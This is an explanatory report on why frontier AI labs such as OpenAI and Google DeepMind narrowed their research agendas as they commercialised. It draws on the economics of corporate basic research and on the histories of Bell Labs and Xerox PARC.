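# How commercial focus narrows the research portfolios of frontier AI labs

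## What did the frontier labs work on before they had products?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These large models learn from language, code and images, and people use them for tasks from answering questions to writing software. The best-known frontier labs today are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The older labs began as research groups with little or nothing to sell. Their researchers worked on game-playing programs, robots, protein structures and machine translation, often in the same lab, and published much of what they found.

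This began to change around 2019, when training large models had become expensive enough that OpenAI needed investors, and then customers. Over the following years, several labs ended older lines of research, moved them into the teams that build general-purpose models, or stopped publishing the results. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how much commercial pressure caused these changes.

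### The labs and who paid for them

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015 and sold nothing until June 2020. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) listed Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys among its donors. The funders had committed $1 billion in total, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

DeepMind was founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and funded it from then on. Its work mostly reached customers through Google's products. According to Google DeepMind's company history, one example is WaveNet, a text-to-speech model that became the voice of the Google Assistant.

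Google Brain began in 2011 at X, Google's unit for speculative projects, and was always closer to products than DeepMind. It was meant from the start, in part, to explore how AI could change Google's existing products. Google used its methods in translation, search ranking and online advertising. In 2017, Google Brain researchers invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models.

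Facebook, now Meta, set up its Fundamental AI Research group, FAIR, in 2013 and funded it from its advertising business. Microsoft Research, a broad computer-science laboratory founded in 1991, was likewise part of a company with an existing business, in its case selling software. Microsoft Research fits the definition of a frontier lab only loosely, because for years Microsoft got its most capable models from OpenAI.

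Anthropic was the last of these labs to form. According to the investor site InterCapital, seven former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 after differences over OpenAI's direction on safety, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023. Private investors funded the company. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and language models were Anthropic's main subject from the beginning. It started without a robotics or games group, so it had less research to narrow. The lack of famous closures at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that a lab can sell products and keep a wide range of research.

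### What the early agendas contained

OpenAI's founders presented the lack of a business as a research advantage. In their 2015 statement, they described the new lab as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They strongly encouraged researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world.

Six months later OpenAI (2016) published a list of four technical goals. The first was to measure progress with a single score for how well an agent (a program that acts to reach a goal) does across a wide range of test environments. These included games, robotics and language tasks, all with the same format for inputs and actions so that one agent could attempt them all. The second was a robot, built from off-the-shelf hardware, that could do basic housework. The third was an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask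 for clarification when the description was ambiguous. The fourth was a single agent that could solve any game in the initial set of tests.

Language later became OpenAI's business, but a reader in 2016 could not have predicted that from this list. OpenAI wrote that promising algorithms existed for narrow language tasks such as parsing and translation, but none for carrying on a conversation or following complex instructions. It also reserved a significant fraction of its research effort for fundamental work, especially ideas that did not fit its current worldview, saying that its current ideas would not be enough.

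Bob McGrew, later OpenAI's head of research, spent part of 2016 teaching a robot to play checkers. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he remembers the work as fun and "really far away from any form of commercialization".

DeepMind planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else, as co-founder Demis Hassabis explained in a February 2016 lecture (University of Oxford, 2016). It used games for the first step. A game has clear rules and a score, and a program can easily play it thousands of times, so researchers can quickly see whether a learning method works. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score.

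DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, using methods it hoped to carry over from games to other problems. Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* that the program combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one that proposed the next move and one that predicted the winner. DeepMind trained the networks on 30 million moves from human games, until they could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The program then played thousands of games against itself and adjusted its networks by trial and error. Very little of this method is specific to Go, and Hassabis hoped it would one day extend to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. During the match, he told a reporter that DeepMind cared about games only so far as they were useful for testing its ideas (Fortune, 2016).

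DeepMind moved on to harder games, and in 2019 its AlphaStar system beat a top professional at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. By then the lab had also turned to science. *AlphaFold* (Senior, Jumper and Hassabis, 2022) describes its system for predicting the shape of proteins as DeepMind's first significant milestone in scientific discovery. The team that built it included structural biologists and physicists. Other DeepMind groups forecast the weather, searched for faster sorting algorithms and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors. Google Brain had projects in robotics and in machine-generated music and art.

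FAIR differed more in how it worked than in what it studied. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired to run it, told The Next Web (2020) that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the lab. He made open research central to it, and by 2020 FAIR was publishing almost all of its work and releasing most of its code. Meta's *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023) lists among FAIR's successes a model that recognises objects in images and another that translates between 100 languages without passing through English. But by FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook had placed it inside a larger AI organisation, alongside teams doing applied research and technology development.

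These agendas covered many subjects but had a fairly narrow purpose. OpenAI wrote that its projects had "shared cores" and that it meant to use them to develop general learning algorithms. DeepMind treated Go as a test. A lab that uses a robot or a board game to test general methods can drop it when a better test or method turns up, and still claim to be pursuing the same goal. Some of the breadth also came from not knowing what would work. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman, by then its chief executive, wrote that the founders began around a kitchen table, "wondering what research we should do". He was arguing for a new corporate structure, which gave him a reason to make the early lab look unformed, but the 2016 list fits his description.

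### The turn toward products

OpenAI changed in steps, each related to the price of compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. The new company had about 100 people. OpenAI said that their daily work would not change and that it would focus on developing new technology, "not commercial products".

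In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). The investment let OpenAI avoid that, and it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it.

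That position lasted eleven months, until OpenAI (2020) opened a paid service in June 2020 that let outside developers send text to its GPT-3 models and get text back. Its reasons included the need for funding and the chance to learn how people use and misuse AI systems. It also wrote that the service had pushed it to "sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". Brockman had predicted in 2019 that a product would change the lab's focus, and within a year the company was describing such a change as a benefit.

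ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and "sparked an AI gold rush" (Fortune, 2024). In a May 2025 message to staff, Altman wrote that over the previous two and a half years, roughly the period since ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had gone from a research lab to a "global product company" with hundreds of millions of users (OpenAI, 2025).

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, wrote that the new group's research would help power the next generation of Google's products. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that they would form "a single, focused unit" and would need to work faster and simplify decision-making. Google Research, the division that Brain left, kept algorithms,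 privacy, quantum computing, health and climate.

### Portfolios, shares and the fate of a research line

A lab's research portfolio is the set of research lines it funds and the share of staff, money and compute each one receives. Exploratory work, such as McGrew's checkers robot, has no planned product use and an uncertain result, and any benefit may be years away. Managers choose product-linked work, such as making GPT-3 run faster for paying developers, because they expect it to improve something the company sells now or will sell soon. Many projects fall between the two, and a project can move from one category to the other while the daily work stays the same. For example, the Transformer paper presented research on machine translation, and that research later became the basis of an industry.

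A lab's research portfolio narrows when a larger share of its spending goes to fewer lines of research. Because the labs have grown so fast, a line's share can shrink even as its budget grows. Suppose a lab spends $100 million in a year and gives $20 million of it to robotics. Three years later it spends $2 billion and gives robotics $60 million. The robotics budget has tripled, but its share has fallen from 20% to 3%.

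Those figures are invented, but labs have grown on that scale. OpenAI's founding donors committed $1 billion for the lab's foreseeable future. In its most recent quarter, the company reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). A lab that grows this much can truthfully claim to spend more than ever on long-term research even as that research becomes a small part of its work. A critic can also point to the falling share and overlook that the researchers have more money than before. A research line's budget indicates how much work it can support, while its share of spending reflects what the lab's managers preferred when they had more to spend.

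When a line does leave the portfolio, or seems to, one of three things has happened to it:

- Ended: the work stops, as when OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020.
- Absorbed: the work continues inside a team that builds general-purpose models, as when OpenAI broke up its second robotics team in November 2026 and moved the robotics researchers into its main research group.
- Unpublished: the work continues but the lab no longer makes it public, as when OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper but kept the models themselves behind a paid service.

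GPT-3 is a partial case, since outsiders could still read about the method. Outsiders can easily confuse the three outcomes. A lab's paper count falls whether it has stopped a line of work or only stopped publishing on it, and the press reports a team's closure even if everyone on the team keeps working on the same problem under another manager.

Absorption can also happen without a company announcing that it has dropped a subject. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building models across Google Research would move into Google DeepMind, putting "compute-intensive model building" in one place. Google presented this as a simplification. It also left researchers with unusual ideas for large models one place in the company to ask for chips.

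### Two explanations

The commercial explanation is that the labs gave up promising work because it did not bring in revenue soon enough. Chips are scarce, and those serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. A company with investors to repay will also favour research that makes money.

The scientific explanation is that general-purpose models turned out to work better. On this view, a lab that once needed separate teams for games, translation and robots now needs one very good model, and keeping the separate teams would waste money even if the lab sold nothing. OpenAI made this argument before it had products or needed to justify closing teams, although it did so while announcing a billion-dollar deal. In the July 2019 post about that deal, an investment from Microsoft, Brockman listed advances in vision, video games, translation, board games, speech, image generation, robotic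 control and writing, and attributed them all to deep neural networks with ever more computing power.

The same person often gives both explanations. In April 2026 Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* why the company had given up Sora, its video-generation product. His scientific reason was that Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI has always aimed for. He also said that OpenAI could not sustain both branches while compute was limited, and that compute was limited because customers wanted so much of it.

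If commercial pressure is the main reason labs drop lines of research, they should cut work that is far from revenue even where no general model can yet do the job, and the cuts should come when money or chips are short. If scientific judgement is the main reason, labs should drop the lines where general models have caught up, and the old problems should reappear in the work of the general-model teams. Labs under little pressure to sell should also drop the same lines at about the same time.

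## Why would a company pay for open-ended research, and when does it stop?

The commercial explanation rests on an older claim in economics, that a company will spend too little on exploratory research because others collect most of the benefit. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, made this argument about basic science. Economists have since tried to explain why large companies nevertheless paid for basic research for decades, and why many of them later stopped.

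### Why companies underinvest in basic research

Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, begins with the difficulty of predicting where a basic discovery will be useful. A result in polymer chemistry might matter for textiles, tyres and aircraft, but a company that makes only tyres would pay for all the research and profit from a small part of it. Nelson concluded that a company with many kinds of product has more reason to fund basic research, because a surprising result is more likely to help one of its existing businesses.

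In economics, appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that the funding firm can keep. A spillover is the benefit that others, including rivals, get from the research without paying for it.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow gave three reasons to expect too little private research. One is risk, which nobody can fully insure against because researchers who get paid for failing have less reason to succeed. A large company can act as its own insurer by running many projects that are each small compared with its revenue, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

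Another reason is that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. A company that keeps a discovery to itself still reveals part of it by using it, and its staff take what they know to their next employer. Patents help only up to a point. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, a patent might cover products made with it. But an inventor who reads the result and then tests related metals has also used the discovery, and no patent office could work out what she owes.

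Arrow's remaining reason is that knowledge costs the same to produce whether one factory or a thousand use it. Society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in further research. Charging another scientist for an idea is harder than charging a manufacturer for a process, and the idea's value is harder to estimate.

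In his paper, Arrow also argued that it makes sense to try many approaches at the start of an investigation, when researchers have little reason to prefer one over another, and to drop the less promising ones as results come in. A lab that followed this advice would narrow its portfolio over time even without commercial pressure, which is roughly the scientific explanation for narrowing. But Arrow added that each decision should draw on everything learned so far in every project, and he did not expect competing companies to share that much information.

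Nelson (2006) revisited his argument almost fifty years later in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. He stood by most of it but corrected two assumptions. He had thought nobody could patent scientific findings, but courts had since allowed many such patents. He had also thought basic researchers took little interest in practical uses. He changed his mind after studying the transistor, which was invented at Bell Labs, and he listed computer science among the fields where researchers often seek deep understanding and a practical result at the same time. In such a field, exploratory projects are harder to separate from product-linked ones, and a company may do fairly basic research for ordinary business reasons.

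### A choice between two projects

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the share of the payoff a company keeps. Suppose a company can afford one of two projects that cost the same. The incremental project pays 10 with probability 0.8, and the exploratory project pays 100 with probability 0.2.

| Project | Expected value to society | Share the company keeps | Expected value to the company |
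|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Exploratory, company with close rivals | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Exploratory, monopolist | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 60% | 12 |

The exploratory project is worth two and a half times as much to society as the incremental one, but a company with close rivals picks the incremental one. The exploratory project earns a company more only if it keeps over 36% of the project's value, because 36% of 20 is 7.2, the company's return from the incremental project. A monopolist that keeps 60% would therefore choose the exploratory project. AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, was roughly in that position.

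Delay can reverse the monopolist's choice. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the 12 it expects from the exploratory project is worth less than the incremental project's 7.2 when it arrives more than about five years later.

A monopolist's existing profits can also weaken its incentive to invent. Arrow compared a monopolist with an inventor who sells to a competitive industry, setting aside the problem of copying. If a monopolist already earns 50 from a product and an invention would raise that to 80, it gains only 30. An outside inventor, who has no existing profit to replace, could earn up to 80. Arrow showed that on these terms the monopolist always has the weaker incentive. The only argument he accepted for monopoly was that a monopolist may keep a larger share of the gains from its discoveries. In the earlier example of the exploratory project, success would bring the monopolist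 60. If success also destroyed an existing product worth 24 to the company, the project would be worth 0.2 × (60 − 24) = 7.2, no better than the incremental one.

### Why some companies pay anyway

According to AcaWiki's summary, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg treated basic research in a 1990 paper as a very long-term investment, which suits companies that can plan far ahead. Such a company can profit from a discovery even if it cannot keep it secret, because its head start lets it bring out products and file patents before its rivals catch up. Rosenberg also argued that a company with its own researchers gets more out of the science that universities publish.

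Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed this last point in 1989 and 1990. They used the term absorptive capacity for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Their central claim was that absorbing outside knowledge takes effort and investment, and Lim (2000) took this as the starting point for a doctoral thesis. A company that closes its research group saves their salaries but loses the people who could have told it which outside results mattered.

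In the 1910s, the American chemical company DuPont tried repeatedly to make viscose rayon from British patents, but failed because it had nobody with the scientific knowledge to make them work. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes how DuPont eventually had to form a joint venture with a British firm that already knew how to make it.

The wider evidence for absorptive capacity as a motive is mixed. If companies do research mainly to keep up with universities, they should do more of it where universities are strong. But *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) found that American corporate research arose when the country's universities lagged behind the world's best. Companies seem to have done the science themselves because they could not get it elsewhere. In more recent data, *The Effect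 of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that university inventions replace corporate inventions and reduce companies' demand for their own research. Companies responded little or not at all to new abstract knowledge by itself, although people trained at universities did help them innovate.

### What happens when rivals use the research

A company deciding how much research to do has to weigh its own use of the results against its rivals' use of them. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, built a model of this choice and tested it on 35 years of data. In the model, a company first decides how much research to do, then how much to invent, and then competes with one rival. It chooses the amount of research, r, that gives the highest value of

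Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r; λ)·d₀ − γ·r

Here d₀ is how much the company invents and d₁ is how much its rival invents. Π is the company's profit from its products, which falls when the rival invents more. φ is the company's cost per unit of invention. This cost falls as the company does more research (r) and as λ, its ability to use that research, rises. γ is the price of a unit of research. The rival's inventions also become cheaper as r rises, and θ measures how easily the rival learns.

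The company should keep adding research until the savings from the last unit, in cheaper inventions, equal the cost of that unit plus the profit lost because the rival learns from it. In the simplest version of the model, a higher λ leads to more research and a higher θ to less. If the two companies also adjust their inventions in response to each other, the effect on research could go either way, so determining its direction requires data.

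Arora and colleagues gathered about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents from 3,807 listed American manufacturers, covering 1980 to 2015. They counted a citation to a company's paper as internal use if it came from the company's own patent and as a spillover if it came from another company's, giving spillovers more weight the more the two companies' markets overlapped. They then tracked whether each company published more or less after its own inventors, or its rivals, had used its earlier papers.

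A fashionable field could distort this comparison, since a company will publish more in it and its rivals will also cite more. To correct for this, the study used differences in state tax credits for research. A tax credit makes it cheaper for rivals to invent, so they cite more, but it does not make the science more promising.

Before this correction, 10% more internal citations was associated with about 0.7% more papers two years later, and 10% more rival citations with about 0.8% fewer. With the correction, the decrease for rival citations was about 1.5%. For a company publishing the average of 19 papers a year, one more rival citation meant about 0.2 fewer papers, and one more internal citation meant about a third of a paper more. Investors seem to have valued research in a similar way, because a company's research added more to its market value when its own patents cited it, and less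 when rivals' patents did.

The tax credits correct only the estimate for rival citations, so the benefit of internal use may be overstated. Even so, the results fit the model well. Much of the outside use came from companies that were not close competitors and did little harm. Companies with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for market overlap. A company would still have trouble avoiding the harmful use, because the papers its own inventors cited, which were the most useful to it, also drew about ten times as many outside citations as its other papers.

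Over the whole period, the number of papers these companies published relative to their sales fell by about 60%, while their patenting showed no clear trend. The rate at which rivals' patents cited the companies' science rose by about 350%, compared with 150% for the companies' own patents. *The risk of research* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that the two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but that rival citations were twice as common by 2015.

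Arora and colleagues calculated that these changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in publications. This is probably too high, because they multiplied an estimate suited to small changes by the full 350% rise in rival citations. If their estimated logarithmic relationship held over the whole range, that rise would cut publications by about 20%, and the growth in internal use would offset part of the cut. Spillovers seem to have contributed to the decline in corporate research, but most of it must have other causes.

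Market structure may be one of them. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, a shorter article with the same title as the 2019 review, Arora and Belenzon (2023) note that many of the great corporate labs belonged to large companies with few competitors, which protected them from spillovers. DuPont had little competition when it developed nylon. Between 1994 and 2015, the number of papers its scientists published fell from 749 a year to 245, while its patents more than doubled. The company still invested in R&D, but it was doing much less research and more development.

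Research is hard to manage inside a company because it takes a long time and has few milestones that a non-expert can judge. In their 2019 review, Arora and colleagues argue that it therefore survives there only if someone shields it from short-term targets. But a lab with that protection can drift away from the business that pays for it. Arora and colleagues expect companies to continue doing research where they have equipment or data that outsiders lack and can keep enough of the results from their rivals.

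### Racing to the same problems

Competition also affects which problems companies choose, even when they spend heavily on research. Suppose two labs can each work on one of two problems, a hot one worth 30 and a less popular one worth 15. A lab working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8. If both labs work on the same problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it rises only to 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

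If the labs split up, the expected value is 3/8 × 45, or about 16.9. If both choose the hot problem, it is 1/2 × 30 = 15, so splitting up is better for society. But a lab that joins its rival on the hot problem has an even chance of winning the race and expects 7.5, compared with 5.6 from working alone on the quieter problem. Both labs therefore choose the hot problem, and each takes part of its gain from the other.

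The probabilities come from Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), which extends this reasoning to a whole economy with a fixed number of researchers. They find that, in the standard model of a patent race, competition sends too many researchers to the lines with the highest expected return and too few to the rest. The crowded lines aren't necessarily important, and can consist of small improvements in a field where success comes easily. By their rough calculation, the best allocation of researchers could produce about 20% more value than the competitive one.

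The loss may be much larger once researchers can move on to new problems. A good problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, but a lab in a race ignores this because a rival may solve it first. All of this holds even if every inventor receives the full value of the invention, so the distortion adds to the spillover problem. Patents do not help, since they give a company rights to a solution and not to an unsolved problem.

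Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two further distortions. Companies race toward easy but less valuable discoveries, and they choose difficult inventions when these let them keep more of the value. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes can leave society worse off than no policy. To point companies in the right direction, a government would need to know about the inventions they could have made but did not.

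These models do not show that a concentrated portfolio is always wasteful, because that depends largely on how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how easily they can switch lines of research. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that Bryan and Lemus assume researchers switch freely and do not duplicate work. Under those conditions, it is best to put everyone on the most valuable problem, solve it, and then move everyone to the next.

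Even a company with no rivals can drift away from exploratory work without anyone deciding to end it. In a 1991 paper on how organisations learn, James March distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the improvement of what an organisation already does. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that rewards whatever has recently worked will keep moving people and money toward it. The organisation will get better at its current business while losing the ability to find another.

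### How well this fits AI labs

In March 2023, Arora and Belenzon wrote that corporate research still flourished in AI, unlike in most other fields. Their example was Google Translate, which drew on computer scientists, software engineers, chip designers and database engineers within one company. Frontier labs fit the 2019 review's description of where corporate research is likely to last, because they have chips and data that few universities can match. The statistical estimates are harder to apply to these labs, because they come from listed manufacturers and are based on papers and patents, which miss much of what an AI lab learns.

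The share of value a lab keeps is the assumption most likely to differ. A lab that keeps its methods secret can keep more of a discovery's value than one that publishes everything. If secrecy raised the company's share of the exploratory project's value from 25% to 40%, the project would be worth 8 to it, and it would choose exploration. By this reasoning, labs should do more exploratory research as they become more secretive. If they have done less, spillovers are unlikely to be the main reason.

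Secrecy has limits, however. Arrow's point that staff carry knowledge between firms applies strongly in AI. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Published work spreads even further. OpenAI built GPT-3 on Google's Transformer, and could do so quickly because it already employed people who understood the paper. This spillover hurt Google and benefited OpenAI, which had the absorptive capacity to use it.

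A general-purpose model also changes how much use a lab can make of its own research. A better way of training the model can improve every product built on it, much as Nelson's diversified company could find a use for almost any discovery. In Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's terms, λ is high for this research and low for work on robots or proteins, unless the lab also has a robot or drug business. The theory therefore predicts that labs will tend to cut the research furthest from the general-purpose model. Very open-ended work on training methods may survive while a fairly practical robotics project closes. But the scientific explanation predicts much the same pattern, except where general-purpose models still cannot do the job.

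The two-project example also assumes that the company has no more profitable use for its resources. If a lab could earn a profit of 13 by using the same chips to serve customers, even the monopolist would run neither project, because it expects only 12 from the exploratory one. Heavy demand for a lab's products can therefore make the lab richer while making its exploratory research harder to justify.

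Most labs also cannot insure themselves in the way Arrow described, which requires each project to be small compared with the company's revenue. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a loss-making company such as OpenAI depends on investors to cover its failures. Google and Meta can take such risks more easily because their advertising businesses can pay for them, but by Arrow's argument they also have more existing profit to protect.

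The racing models fit the frontier labs fairly well in that several labs are building similar general-purpose AI systems at the same time and duplicate much of each other's work. Within a single lab, the case for concentration is stronger. A lab can move its chips from one experiment to another in a day, which is close to the free switching that Bryan and Lemus assume. Specialists are harder to move, and a lab that has let its roboticists go may need years to rebuild the team.

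The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows how likely each research outcome is. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had been wrong to treat these probabilities as known, since in many cases nobody had even imagined what eventually happened. A manager who ranked OpenAI's projects by expected value in 2016 might well have kept the housework robot and cut the language research that later became the company's business.

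## What do Bell Labs and Xerox PARC show?

AT&T had the American telephone market largely to itself for most of the twentieth century, and the copier company Xerox had similar protection from rivals for about fifteen years. Both companies paid for laboratories that invented far more than the companies could sell, and both eventually cut back on that research.

### Bell Labs under the telephone monopoly

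The company that became AT&T did not at first want a laboratory. In 1885 the head of its patent department, T. D. Lockwood, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors", as quoted in Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (2020). At the time, large companies bought most of their inventions from outsiders. They began to set up their own laboratories around 1900, mainly to defend against new technologies, according to *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021). AT&T, for example, worried that radio would hurt its telegraph business. Bell Labs became a separate company within the AT&T group in 1925.

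Telephone customers paid for the research at Bell Labs. Each local Bell company gave AT&T a percentage of its revenue, and AT&T used part of this to fund the Labs. Western Electric, which made the group's equipment, paid for the development of particular products. When regulators set telephone rates, they generally let the telephone companies count such payments as costs. The research budget therefore depended on how many people had telephones, and hardly at all on whether the previous year's research had succeeded.

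Bell Labs was part of the Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, put the Bell System's 1974 revenue at 1.7% of American GDP, a larger share than Apple or Alphabet had in 2020. It had a million employees, provided over 85% of local telephone service and held 82% of the telephone equipment market.

By the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, 1,200 of them with doctorates. Its researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and would soon write the Unix operating system. AT&T also supported Claude Shannon's mathematical work on information, most of which other companies could use for free. Works in Progress argues that AT&T could afford to do this because any advance in communication would help the owner of the telephone network more than anyone else.

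Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs, thought the Labs benefited from a loose connection to the market. It gave researchers real problems to work on but left them time for ones that might take many years.

A monopoly could also suppress its own laboratory's inventions. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared customers would call less if their conversations could be recorded. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite this as an example of Arrow's point that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention that replaces its existing sales.

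### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and left the Bell System intact, but AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. In *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated its effect by comparing how often other companies' patents cited Bell's with how often similar patents outside the decree were cited. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) shows that citations to the two groups followed almost the same path until 1956. Bell's patents then received more citations than the others until about 1960, near the time they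 expired.

Over the first five years, citations to Bell's patents by later inventions rose by 17%, or about 1,000. More than two-thirds of the increase came from small or young companies and individual inventors. Almost none of it was in telecommunications, where free patents were of little use to a rival because Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

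The estimate does not depend on the transistor, although Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the commercial semiconductor industry get started. David Rosenthal, a former researcher at Sun Microsystems, points out in *The Death Of Corporate Research Labs* (2020) that AT&T also had to license the source code of Unix. Licensed universities could share improvements with one another, and much of today's open-source software grew out of this sharing.

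The decree greatly reduced the value of broad research to AT&T. According to Watzinger and colleagues, 58% of its patents were mainly used outside telecommunications, in industries it could no longer enter. Bell Labs still went on doing basic research for decades, most likely because its income did not depend on selling the results. This suggests that the share of value a company can keep is not all that determines whether it funds such research. Works in Progress suggests that the decree probably discouraged research in large companies, but does not measure the effect.

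### The break-up and Lucent

A second government lawsuit, filed in 1974, ended with the break-up of the Bell System on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies took over local telephone service. AT&T kept long-distance calls, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, but the regional companies could now buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The New York Times warned on the day of the break-up that Bell Labs might lose research money and turn toward short-term product development.

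Watzinger and Schnitzer tested that fear with patent data. They compared Bell's successor companies with a mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's earlier record. After the break-up, the successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison group, a drop of 24%. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations.

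Patents by all American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to similar fields. Inventions also became more varied, as the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7%, and by 8.9% with Bell's own patents left out. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the Bell System had been trying too few approaches to telecommunications. Even a laboratory with a very broad portfolio can leave its field narrower than several competing companies would.

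AT&T's research did not collapse immediately after the company's break-up. Fortune reported in January 1989 that AT&T's R&D budget had grown from about $2 billion a year then to $2.7 billion, and that about 10% of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. The Labs' president, Ian Ross, said that ideas were becoming products about 30% faster. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 has won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, including one for Yann LeCun, who later worked at FAIR.

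These figures are less reassuring than they look. Prizes and highly cited patents from the 1980s owed much to people AT&T hired and projects it began while it was still a monopoly. The 30% estimate came from an executive with a reason to defend the new arrangement.

In 1996 AT&T moved its equipment business and most of Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent. Lucent had no telephone subscribers to support its research and had to sell equipment against strong competitors. Its sales collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, and it cut staff heavily. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008, 24 years after the break-up, the combined company pulled Bell Labs out of basic physics to concentrate on areas such as networks and software. Losing the monopoly left the Labs less protected, but the deepest cuts came when their owner was short of money.

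### Xerox PARC and the business that paid for it

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970, with profits from the first successful plain-paper office copier, the Model 914. Customers leased the machine for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and paid four cents for each copy after that. Xerox's patents kept rivals away through the 1960s.

PARC hired many of its researchers from the publicly funded project that had developed the computer mouse. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with windows and a mouse. They also developed the laser printer, a word processor that ordinary office workers could use, and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building.

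The usual story is that Xerox failed to recognize the value of PARC's work and let Apple and Microsoft take the personal computer market. Steve Jobs visited PARC in 1979 and used many of its ideas at Apple. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on PARC's word processor, left for Microsoft, where he developed its Office programs.

Xerox did sell a computer based on this work, the Star, which it launched in 1981 at about $16,600 per workstation. An office needed several workstations, a network and a printer to get much benefit. IBM's first personal computer, launched the same year, started at about $1,600. Xerox also sold laser printers, beginning with a large, fast model in 1977. Those sales eventually ran to billions of dollars, enough to repay its spending on PARC many times over.

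In *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) offer a better explanation of why Xerox succeeded with the printer and failed with so much else. In their sense, a business model sets out who will buy a product, why, how they will pay and what it will cost to supply. They argue that managers who have succeeded with one model judge everything that follows by it. Xerox leased large machines and earned money on every page, so the laser printer suited its model, but a cheap computer sold through shops, with software from other companies, did not.

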